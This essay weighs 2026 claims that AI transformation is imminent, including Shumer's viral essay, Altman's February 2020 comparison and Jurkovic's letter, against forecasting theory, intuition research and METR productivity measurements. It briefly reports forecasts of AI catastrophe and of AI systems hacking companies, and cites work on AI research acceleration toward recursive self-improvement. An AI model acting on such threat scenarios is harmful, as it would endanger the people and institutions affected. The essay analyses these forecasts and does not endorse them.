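# Weighing the feeling that AI transformation is near against evidence and historical comparisons

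## The claim that AI now feels like February 2020

In 2026, a number of people close to AI said that the moment felt like February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading between countries but most people in Europe and the Americas still lived as usual. A few weeks later, their schools and offices had closed. The comparison got a great deal of attention. Forecasts of how AI will change society draw on such impressions from people who work with the systems every day, along with researchers' measurements of what the systems can do and economists' studies of how fast earlier technologies spread.

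The impression is a feeling of imminence, a strong sense that very large change is close that is not based on an explicit calculation. Forecasters of such change often use the term "transformative AI" for AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Some of the people who invoked February 2020 meant the loss of office jobs, and at least one meant a threat to human survival.

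### Who made the comparison

The comparison reached its widest audience through *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), an essay that Matt Shumer posted on X on February 10. Shumer is the co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells AI writing software. He asked readers to remember how odd it would have seemed in February 2020 to hear that someone was stockpiling toilet paper, and he placed AI at the same early stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid." Fortune ran a shortened version of the essay the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

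His argument starts from his own job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find the work finished. The AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what did not work. Two models released on February 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, convinced him that something had changed. In the long version, part of which Twyman reposted in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, he wrote that Codex had something that "felt, for the first time, like judgment."

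He then predicts that everyone else will have the same experience. He argues that AI companies worked on coding first because AI that writes code helps build the next AI, and that they are now moving on to law, finance, medicine and other work that people do at a screen. He reports that the people building these systems expect this within one to five years, and in the long version he adds that he thinks "less" is more likely. He also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.

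Shumer writes about software from his own experience, but he is extrapolating when he writes about other professions, and he offers little evidence for it. For law, he has two conflicting anecdotes. The managing partner of a large firm uses AI for hours a day, while a lawyer friend keeps finding reasons why it won't work at his firm. Shumer treats the partner as an early example of what is coming and the friend as someone who has not caught up. He may be right, but the anecdotes alone can't show it.

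Readers split over the essay. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, reported that it had drawn more than 80 million views on X in little more than a week, and objected that the panic ignored the evidence. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply published in Fortune, granted that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed but called the rest of the piece irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, described the evidence as "almost entirely personal." He also rejected the pandemic comparison because AI, unlike a virus, reaches people through markets, regulation and procurement. Shumer had already conceded that legal accountability, regulation and institutional inertia would slow adoption, though he thought they would only delay it.

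Other critics attacked his motives. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* quotes Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, who mocked a man who sells AI tools for telling people that their only way out is to pay for AI tools. The conflict of interest is real but a little indirect, because the subscriptions Shumer recommended in Fortune were ChatGPT and Claude, at $20 a month, not his own company's product. *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* reports that he later said AI had helped him write the essay and that even a 20 percent chance of disruption on this scale would justify the warning. That defense requires much less confidence than the essay conveys, since he wrote it as if he were certain.

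Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the present to early 2020 at an event on the company's policy proposals for superintelligence. OpenAI posted the transcript on April 6 in *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). Altman recalled that in late January or early February of 2020, OpenAI's researchers were checking COVID case numbers every day and planning to work from home. They had put copper on some of the door handles, and a journalist made fun of them for it. One cold night, expecting a lockdown, he put on a mask and walked around San Francisco for several hours, looking into full bars and restaurants. He passed one other man in a mask, and they nodded at each other. He said he had not felt anything like it so acutely until now. In his view, the models have already reached a certain level and society has not yet digested this.

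Altman said his colleagues had seen the pandemic coming because people who work on something that grows exponentially are quicker to recognize exponential growth elsewhere. Earlier in the same conversation, he had cautioned, "We may be wrong. We may hit some wall." That qualification is easy to overlook beside the vivid story of the night walk.

The starkest version of this claim came from Nikola Jurkovic, a member of the technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. METR's staff page, *Nikola Jurkovic*, lists his work as running evaluations, modeling threats and forecasting AI. A1.ro's *Un cercetător avertizează că 2027 ar putea aduce o criză mai gravă* (2026) describes an open letter to his family and friends that he published on Thanksgiving Day, November 26, 2026. He wrote that this was the first Thanksgiving at which he was not sure that "we will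 live to the next," and warned that 2027 could bring an event much more disruptive than COVID.

*Worse than Covid* (2026), an Indian news report on the letter, reports that he sees a roughly 20 percent chance that people will not be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. Both the Indian and the Romanian report stress that these are his personal assessments. He also advised his family to store about two weeks of food and water, and to keep cash at home in case online banking fails. These preparations would help in a long power cut or a banking outage, but would do little in a catastrophe that people do not survive. So the letter seems to contain at least two forecasts, one of a moderate disruption that a household can prepare for and one of a disaster that it can't, and he gives a probability only for the disaster.

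### Feeling, comparison and measurement

All three men felt that AI transformation was near, and Shumer and Altman described the feeling at length. This feeling might be informative, since someone who uses AI models all day may notice a change before anyone knows how to measure it. It might also reflect the people they spend time with, or a bad week of news.

The comparison with February 2020 is a separate claim. It implies that a few people can already see a very large change that most people can't, and that the change will reach everyone soon and all at once. Someone could share Altman's feeling and still think, as Pavón does, that the pandemic is a poor model for how a technology spreads. Whether the two cases are structurally similar depends on facts about viruses and technologies, not on how anyone feels.

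Measured evidence plays the smallest part. In his full essay, Shumer cites METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability by the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model completes half the time. He reports that it has been doubling roughly every four to seven months. Fortune's version omits this and instead mentions that software companies lost $1 trillion in market value in a week, which reflects investors' fears more than what AI had done. The magazine's readers therefore got the feeling and the comparison without the best number supporting them. Altman cited no figures in his story. Jurkovic pointed to AI systems that had already hacked multiple companies during 2026, causing mostly monetary damage, but his extrapolation to mass harm and deaths in 2027 is a forecast.

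These inputs also overlap. Shumer was reacting to a new model from one of the companies whose progress METR tracks, so his astonishment and METR's trend are partly the same evidence. A forecaster who counts both in full will count some of it twice.

### When, how large, and of what kind

People who talk about "the change" also tend to conflate when it will come with how large it will be. The two news reports on Jurkovic's letter illustrate the difference. *Worse than Covid* reports his prediction that AI will take almost all jobs within ten years, while A1.ro reports his prediction that many of today's jobs could disappear in the next decade. The reports agree on the timing but differ a good deal on the scale. A forecaster needs a separate estimate for each, because evidence that changes one may not change the other.

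The other distinction is between AI's capability, or what it can do, and its impact on work, the economy and daily life. Altman's statements in the summer of 2026 show how much the two can differ. In July he announced that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). In August he admitted that he had been wrong about the pace of change. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected much more disruption very quickly, with the software business up for grabs. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes his explanation for why this didn't happen: "the economy just has so much inertia."

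He was speaking on David Senra's podcast. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, a Czech account of the interview, he gave the example of a Blockbuster video store he rode past on his way to school as a boy, where people kept renting films long after Netflix began mailing DVDs. He said he was a slow adopter too. He still copies messages between applications and sorts his email by hand, although his company makes a tool that could do much of it for him.

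The July and August remarks are compatible, since the first is about capability and the second about impact. But they fit poorly with the story of the night walk. February 2020 was memorable because of the speed of the impact, and in August Altman admitted he had been wrong about how quickly AI would have an impact.

With these distinctions in hand, the main claims look like this:

| Speaker | Claimed change | When | Kind |
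| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shumer | AI is able to cause massive disruption | Possibly by the end of 2026 | Capability |
| Shumer | Other professions go through what software workers have | One to five years, or less | Impact |
| Altman | Extremely capable models | "Quite soon" | Capability |
| Altman | Society digests what the models can do | No date | Impact |
| Jurkovic | An event more disruptive than COVID | 2027 | Impact |
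| Jurkovic | AI takes almost all jobs, or many of them | Within ten years | Impact |

Only some of the claims in these rows are specific enough to be proven false. "Quite soon" has no deadline, and "massive disruption" has no threshold. Jurkovic made the most testable prediction because he named a year and a probability.

### Terms for weighing the claim

Weighing such statements requires a few ideas from forecasting. A *probability* expresses how likely an event is, from 0 to 100 percent. The *odds* are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4.

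A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. The useful base rate for Altman's night walk would be how often people who were as sure as he was that the world was about to change turned out to be right. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from similar past cases, while taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Shumer's account of his Monday takes the inside view almost throughout. The appeal to February 2020 resembles an outside view because it uses a past case, but that case is the only one in its reference class, and the speaker picked it because it felt similar.

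A *likelihood ratio* is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post, quoted by Mediaite, reasoned this way when she argued that if AI-generated text can convince a crowd of people that AI will be the biggest disruption since fire, they should raise their estimate of how disruptive AI will be. The form of the argument is sound, but how far they should raise it depends on how much more likely such an essay was to go viral if AI is about to upend everything than if it isn't. Alarming essays go viral in both cases, so the ratio is probably not far above 1.

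*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20 percent chance will occur. A single outcome can't show whether someone is well calibrated, so if the end of 2027 passes normally, that will neither confirm nor refute Jurkovic's 20 percent. Judging it would take many more forecasts from him or from people who reason as he does.

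Suppose a forecaster has estimated the probability that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and then reads Shumer's essay, Altman's story and Jurkovic's letter. She has to decide how much to change her estimate in response to the feeling that transformation is near, the comparison with February 2020, and the measurements. She could err by changing it too much, as people do in a false alarm, or hardly at all, like the diners Altman saw through the restaurant windows.

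## When a feeling of imminence counts as evidence

A feeling can carry information that the person having it can't explain. In neonatal intensive care, experienced nurses can sometimes tell that an infant is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests come back positive. When researchers first asked how they knew, the nurses couldn't say. The researchers then interviewed them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They later confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and built a training program on them.

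The example comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his long career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had spent his studying experts such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often right. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Both accept that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the answer comes to mind before conscious reasoning starts. By one estimate, a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. A fire commander usually thinks of a single plan, imagines carrying it out, and changes it only if he finds a fault. Each skill takes years of cases to build.

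Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions for trustworthy intuition from this account. The environment must be regular enough that some cues go with some outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. When either condition is missing, people still have intuitions, and these feel the same as trustworthy ones. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. The intensity of a feeling is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, and a forecaster has to ask where the feeling came from.

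### The two conditions applied to AI

The judgment that AI will soon transform society does badly on both experience and regularity. Nobody has lived through a series of AI transformations and learned which signs came before them, and no one alive remembers even the industrial revolution. Kahneman and Klein put the regularity of long-term political events close to zero. They cite Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions, in which highly educated specialists forecast these events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

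That conclusion may be too strong for technology. Unlike wars and elections, the cost of a component or the length of task a model can finish sometimes follows a steady trend for years. But weak regularities like these favor explicit calculation over intuition. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with simple formulas, the formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in only 8, and they did about equally well in 65. Formulas win in noisy settings largely because they apply a weak cue more consistently than people do. If there is a usable signal about when AI will change the economy, a trend line is more likely to capture it than a gut feeling.

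An engineer who gives programming tasks to AI all day learns within minutes or hours whether the code runs. After a few thousand tasks, she may well recognize at a glance which ones the model will get wrong, and after a dozen releases she may have a fair idea of what the next one will manage. Her position is close to the nurse's, though models change faster than infants do, and skill at predicting one model may not carry over to its successor. She also gets less feedback than she might think. In a METR trial, experienced programmers misjudged how much AI tools sped up their work, probably because they could see that the code ran but not how long the same job would have taken without AI.

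Her sense of what the economy will do gets almost no feedback. If she feels in 2026 that most office work will disappear by 2031, she has to wait five years to find out, and even then people will argue about what counts. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some professional tasks but not at others that look similar, and they think this is normal among experts. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but unable to judge whether its stock is underpriced. Confidence earned on the short-term task may spread to the long-term one, where nothing has tested it.

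Shumer's essay moves from apps to law and medicine. Altman has had one clear piece of feedback on his judgment of AI's impact, when he turned out to be wrong about the disruption that would follow GPT-4. That feedback took about three years to arrive, while a fire commander gets more in an afternoon.

### The best case for trusting feelings

Some experiments support trusting feelings more than this account suggests. In eight studies, Pham, Lee and Stephen (*Feeling the Future*, 2012) found that people who trusted their feelings predicted events better than people who didn't, which they called the "emotional oracle effect."

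In most of the studies, the researchers changed how much people trusted their feelings by asking them to describe occasions on which they had rightly relied on a feeling. Some participants had to describe two, which is easy, so they concluded that their feelings were reliable, while others had to describe ten, which is hard, so they concluded that their feelings were unreliable. Both groups then made a prediction in what looked like a separate task. In two of the studies, the researchers instead asked people how much they trusted their feelings. The last column of the table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

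| Prediction | Participants | High trust | Low trust | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic presidential nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% correct | 63.9% correct | 0.24 |
| Box-office ranking of three films | 171 | 47.5% correct | 24.4% correct | 0.57 |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | 104 | 40.9% correct | 24.2% correct | 0.30 |
| Dow Jones index, one week ahead | 135 | Off by 480 points | Off by 655 points | 0.36 |
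| College football champion (knowledgeable half only) | 306 | 56.9% correct | 46.8% correct | 0.30 |
| Local weather in two days | 52 | 47.1% correct | 27.8% correct | 0.60 |
| Local weather in two days | 116 | 35.5% correct | 17.1% correct | 0.28 |
| Local weather in two days | 175 | 53.9% correct | 21.4% correct | 0.48 |

Three of the studies also had a neutral group, whose members described Google searches instead. Across those three, the high-trust group was right 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.4 percent for the neutral group and 31.9 percent for the low-trust group. Trusting one's feelings seemed to improve accuracy much more than distrusting them reduced it.

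Pham and colleagues suggest that a feeling sums up a lot of half-noticed information, more than a person can list when reasoning step by step. Two of their results fit this. Trusting feelings did not improve accuracy among people who knew little about college football. In the last weather study, it helped participants predict local weather two days ahead, but not the weather in Beijing and Melbourne, where the American participants had no experience to draw on. The advantage also disappeared for local weather two weeks ahead, with high-trust participants scoring 30.8 percent and low-trust participants 28.6 percent.

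One reason to doubt this finding is that the *American Idol* study had only two finalists, so a coin flip would have been more accurate than even the high-trust group. Another is that four of the eight studies each tested predictions of a single outcome, such as one nomination or one football game. If trusting feelings only makes people favor the more exciting candidate, they will seem to have foresight in a year when that candidate wins. Pham and colleagues acknowledge a version of this concern about their election study.

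Some of the results also look weaker than reported. In the smallest weather study, the percentages imply that 16 of 34 high-trust participants were right, compared with 5 of 18 low-trust participants. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a z-score of about 1.35, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The published z-score is 2.51, which would make the gap much less likely to arise by chance. Treating the low-trust group's score as a known constant instead of an estimate from 18 people produces that figure, and the same shortcut reproduces the published figure for the election study.

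No independent team seems to have repeated the oracle effect experiments. Readers sometimes confuse them with those in a similarly titled paper by Daryl Bem, who claimed that people can sense future events that nothing in the present could reveal. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat Bem's work. Seven failed and one had a mixed result. These results count against Bem's claim but not against the oracle effect, which is supposed to depend on ordinary knowledge and to vanish without it.

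Even at face value, the studies give little support to a feeling that AI will transform society within a few years. The effect appeared only when participants knew the subject, and it faded when the weather became harder to predict, much as Kahneman and Klein would expect. The longest forecast, of a nomination about six months away, was a choice between two well-known candidates, and it produced the smallest effect of the eight. High-trust participants also felt no surer of their answers than the others. In the election study, the average confidence ratings were 2.87 and 2.88 on a five-point scale. Consulting a feeling may have helped, but the studies contain no evidence that stronger feelings are more accurate.

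### Other things that produce the feeling

Several ordinary causes would make people feel that the change was near whether or not it was, and each pushes the feeling's likelihood ratio toward 1.

One of them is vividness. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. When people hear that a student named Julie read fluently at age four, most guess that her college grades are about as impressive, although the two are only loosely related. A person who watches a model build an app in an afternoon may similarly predict an economic change about as striking as the demonstration.

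New models make AI transformation feel nearer even to people who expected them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for years on the risks of AI, described this in a 2023 essay. He had known about the trends in language models and had predicted fast improvement, but when he tried the latest ones he still felt a jolt, something like "real deal" and "fire alarm." He felt another when he read a paper about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town, who among other things held a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel that he might be living in a simulation himself. But a year earlier, he would have said that researchers would very likely build such a thing soon, so he learned almost nothing new from the demonstration.

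News can do the same. In April 2022 a member of the effective altruism (EA) movement, where many people work on AI risk, retracted a post titled *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The author called it "rash and ill-conceived" and said it had been an attempt to express exasperation at recent AI news. The author withdrew only the call to action and stood by the post's probabilities for roughly human-level AI, a rare public case of someone separating a feeling from a forecast after mixing them.

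Money can also influence the feeling, even when people are sincere. Shumer's business does better if people believe AI is about to change their work, and he would probably feel some excitement about new models whether they were going to upend the economy or only help programmers. A professional whose income depends on work that AI might take over has the opposite incentive, to find each new model disappointing. Both feelings are weaker evidence because these people have reasons for them that are unrelated to whether the forecast is true.

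Fear of something can grow as it gets closer, even when the danger stays the same. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that once he is on the plane he will think a crash much more likely. Knowing this shouldn't make him raise his estimate today. The same may hold for an AI researcher who spends her day looking for ways a model could do harm.

### When many feelings are one observation

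If hundreds of people who work with AI share Shumer's feeling, that is stronger evidence than his feeling alone, but often much weaker than the number of people suggests.

Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence tends to depend on how consistent their information is, whatever its quality, so repetitive but weak evidence makes them overconfident. Colleagues at an AI company, for example, might try the same model in the same week, read the same posts about it and eat lunch together. In what economists call an information cascade, each takes the others' amazement as confirmation of his own and repeats the view more confidently. The next person then has even more reason to believe it, though nobody has learned anything more about the world.

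A statistical formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of asking more people. Suppose *n* people make equally good judgments, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Their average is as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100 / 50.5, or about two. Adding another thousand people from the same circle barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/*r*. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since no one has measured the correlation among AI researchers' feelings about the future, but it probably isn't close to zero for people who share an employer, a city and a product launch.

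A forecaster therefore learns more from a few people in different positions than from many people in the same position. If a hospital administrator, a tax accountant and a programmer who have never read one another's posts each notice that AI has started to do work it couldn't do a year ago, their reports are close to three independent observations. It also helps to ask people for their views before they talk to each other. The February 2020 comparison spread through a single viral essay by Shumer, so people who adopted it after reading the essay added little evidence.

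### When the feeling fails to come

Even if a feeling of imminence is often weak evidence that change is close, people may treat its absence as evidence that change is far off, as Carlsmith once did. When he first heard in 2013 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, he laughed and asked whether it was like the movie *I, Robot*. Later he found the argument strong enough to work on, but he couldn't feel it. He could picture burned cities when he thought of nuclear war, but AI made him think of "nano-bots," which he wasn't good at imagining. One night he asked a colleague how to picture an AI killing them, and the colleague answered, "whirling knives." For some years he took his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong.

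He now gives it less weight, because the same calm persists when nobody doubts the facts. People often don't feel what they can't picture, however probable it is. Young men leaving for war may say they expect to see friends die and still be unprepared when it happens. Everyone knows they will die someday, yet a doctor's estimate in months comes as a shock.

Forecasters can give inconsistent estimates when a future development still feels abstract. In an example Carlsmith uses, someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6, then a distant successor to GPT-4, will be "scary smart." He would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if he actually met such a model, and at 10 percent otherwise. His overall estimate should already be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. But because the frightening model is still abstract to him, he guesses 20 percent for that case, which brings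 his total to only 18 percent. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, he will become much more alarmed, even though he expected it.

Carlsmith made a milder version of this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. He soon realized that he would be much more worried than that if he were faced with such systems.

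A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood, so the chance that her estimate ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten. If a skeptic puts some AI outcome at 2 percent but admits that a good enough demonstration would take him to 20 percent, he must think there is at most a one in ten chance of seeing such a demonstration. If he thinks it is likely, his 2 percent is already too low. Someone who accepted METR's trend in 2025 should have expected roughly the models of February 2026. If using them astonished her, she had reason to check her earlier estimate before raising it.

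Carlsmith acknowledges that the method works only if the future feeling deserves trust, which a nervous flyer's feeling doesn't. He is inclined to trust his future self, who will have seen more. I expect this to hold only partly for forecasts of impact, because someone who has just encountered a new model has learned about its abilities but very little about how quickly hospitals will adopt it.

Closeness can also dull a feeling. People who encounter a long-predicted machine at home, amid their ordinary routines, may decide that it can't be the momentous thing they had in mind.

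### Fire alarms and the value of calm

Other people's composure can also keep a person calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, built a well-known argument on this. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, explains the argument and then disputes it. It starts from an experiment, published by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, in which students filled out questionnaires while what looked like smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 percent reported it.

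Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they hide their worry and take each other's blank faces as a sign of safety. A fire alarm makes leaving no longer embarrassing, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, will have no such alarm because every sign of it will be open to dispute until very late. He concludes that anyone who waits until worry is socially acceptable will wait too long.

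History offers some support for the view that even insiders can feel far from a breakthrough when they are close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, and he ran the first one in 1942. But many people who said "fifty years" about other inventions were right. People had much the same sense of distance whether they were right or wrong, so the feeling has little value as evidence.

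Grace replies that real fire alarms don't work this way either. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put while an alarm rang. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. She thinks concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone smells something, another gets up to look, and a few risk seeming foolish. Scientists and governments acted on the ozone hole and the early dangers of genetic engineering without any single moment that convinced everyone.

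She accepts that shame about looking afraid makes groups calmer than they should be, and she suggests correcting for it. But the correction can't identify which fears are justified, because by her own reasoning shame also reduces people's worry about spiders and absurd conspiracy theories.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a different problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Millions of people who had never followed AI got a direct sense of where it was going, and it became much easier to discuss its dangers in public and propose policies against them. This was something like an alarm, and it came well before AI had transformed society. Yudkowsky was still partly right, because experts kept disagreeing about how much time was left. By 2026 the social pressure may even have reversed in some places. At a company where everyone expects upheaval within two years, it may be embarrassing to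 say that it will take twenty.

The same test therefore applies to calm as to alarm. If an engineer tries every new model on her firm's accounts and keeps finding the same errors, her lack of excitement is evidence of what those models can do. Someone who hasn't tried them has no such basis for being calm, and their calm is even less reliable because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Calm people may still be right more often than alarmed ones, because very large changes are rare. But a forecaster who starts from a base rate has already allowed for that rarity, and if she lowers her estimate again because the people around her seem relaxed, she counts that rarity twice.

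## How felt effects of AI compare with measured ones

Many people who feel that AI transformation is near got the feeling at work. Shumer got it when he came back after four hours and found that AI had finished an app. Nobody can time the transformation of society, but if a programmer believes AI has doubled her speed, researchers can check by timing her work with and without it.

### The METR trial

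METR ran such a test between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. They earned $150 an hour for taking part.

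Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide, job by job, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Listing the jobs before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can increase both without anyone getting more done.

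The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. Beforehand they expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact the jobs took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Outsiders were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39 percent cut and 54 machine learning experts a 38 percent cut.

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Someone who spends 119 minutes and thinks AI saved her 20 percent of the time must believe the job would otherwise have taken about 149, and she cannot check this. The programmers were much better at judging which jobs would be long. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual ones.

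Screen recordings help explain where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem to take less time.

The trial had only sixteen programmers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. But even if the true slowdown was only 2 percent, the programmers overestimated AI's help by 22 percentage points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed the programmers down.

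The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured is weak evidence about other work and later tools. They thought it arose partly because the projects were large and the programmers knew them well, and they said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects. Shumer was describing a new app, so he may have been right about his own speed. Becker and colleagues also expected more reliable models to do better. They had early signs that an agent, a program that works through a job on its own, could already write the core of many fixes, though it tended to leave out tests and documentation.

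### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. By then many were using agents every day, and a growing share of those METR approached didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they kept some jobs out of the study in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One avoided jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

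METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR prints these as "speedups" of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time. Both intervals include zero, but the people and jobs missing from the study were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR treats the figures as a likely lower bound. It thinks the tools had probably begun to speed programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

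The refusals are evidence too, since people turned down paid work to keep their tools. But most of the programmers in the first trial also kept using Cursor after AI had slowed them down in the study, so being attached to a tool doesn't prove that it saves time.

This left forecasters with only one reliable measurement, which was about a year old. In 2026, a skeptic who kept citing the 19 percent slowdown was describing tools that few programmers still used.

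### Feeling faster and getting more done

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. It asked them about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and about value, meaning how much more useful work they were producing. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

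Felt and measured effects differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. Averaged over the week, the speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, but the academic would never have built the site without AI and gains little from having it. Shumer's four-hour app may be a similar case, since his essay doesn't show what the app was worth to anyone.

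Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually interested in AI. Seven people claimed AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. No one has a reliable way to correct such answers, since that trial is the only study METR knows of that both asked people about their gains and measured them.

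METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It estimated that the tasks they used it for in January 2026 would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher who made the estimate thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because people use the agent where it helps most.

The widest gap between felt and measured effects is at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But on an index of AI benchmarks, Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October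 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

These numbers measure different things. A researcher could write code 12 times as fast and still wait a week for an experiment to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, both for this reason and because people had answered them with little effort. METR also attributed around 80 percent of the speedup to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of roughly 1.7. That estimate is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

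A doubling is still very large, and cautious people had not expected it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not predicted a substantial speedup, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The staff's figure of 12 for their own work may be far off, but the measured speedup supports their sense that something had changed.

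### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has tried to measure the work itself. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

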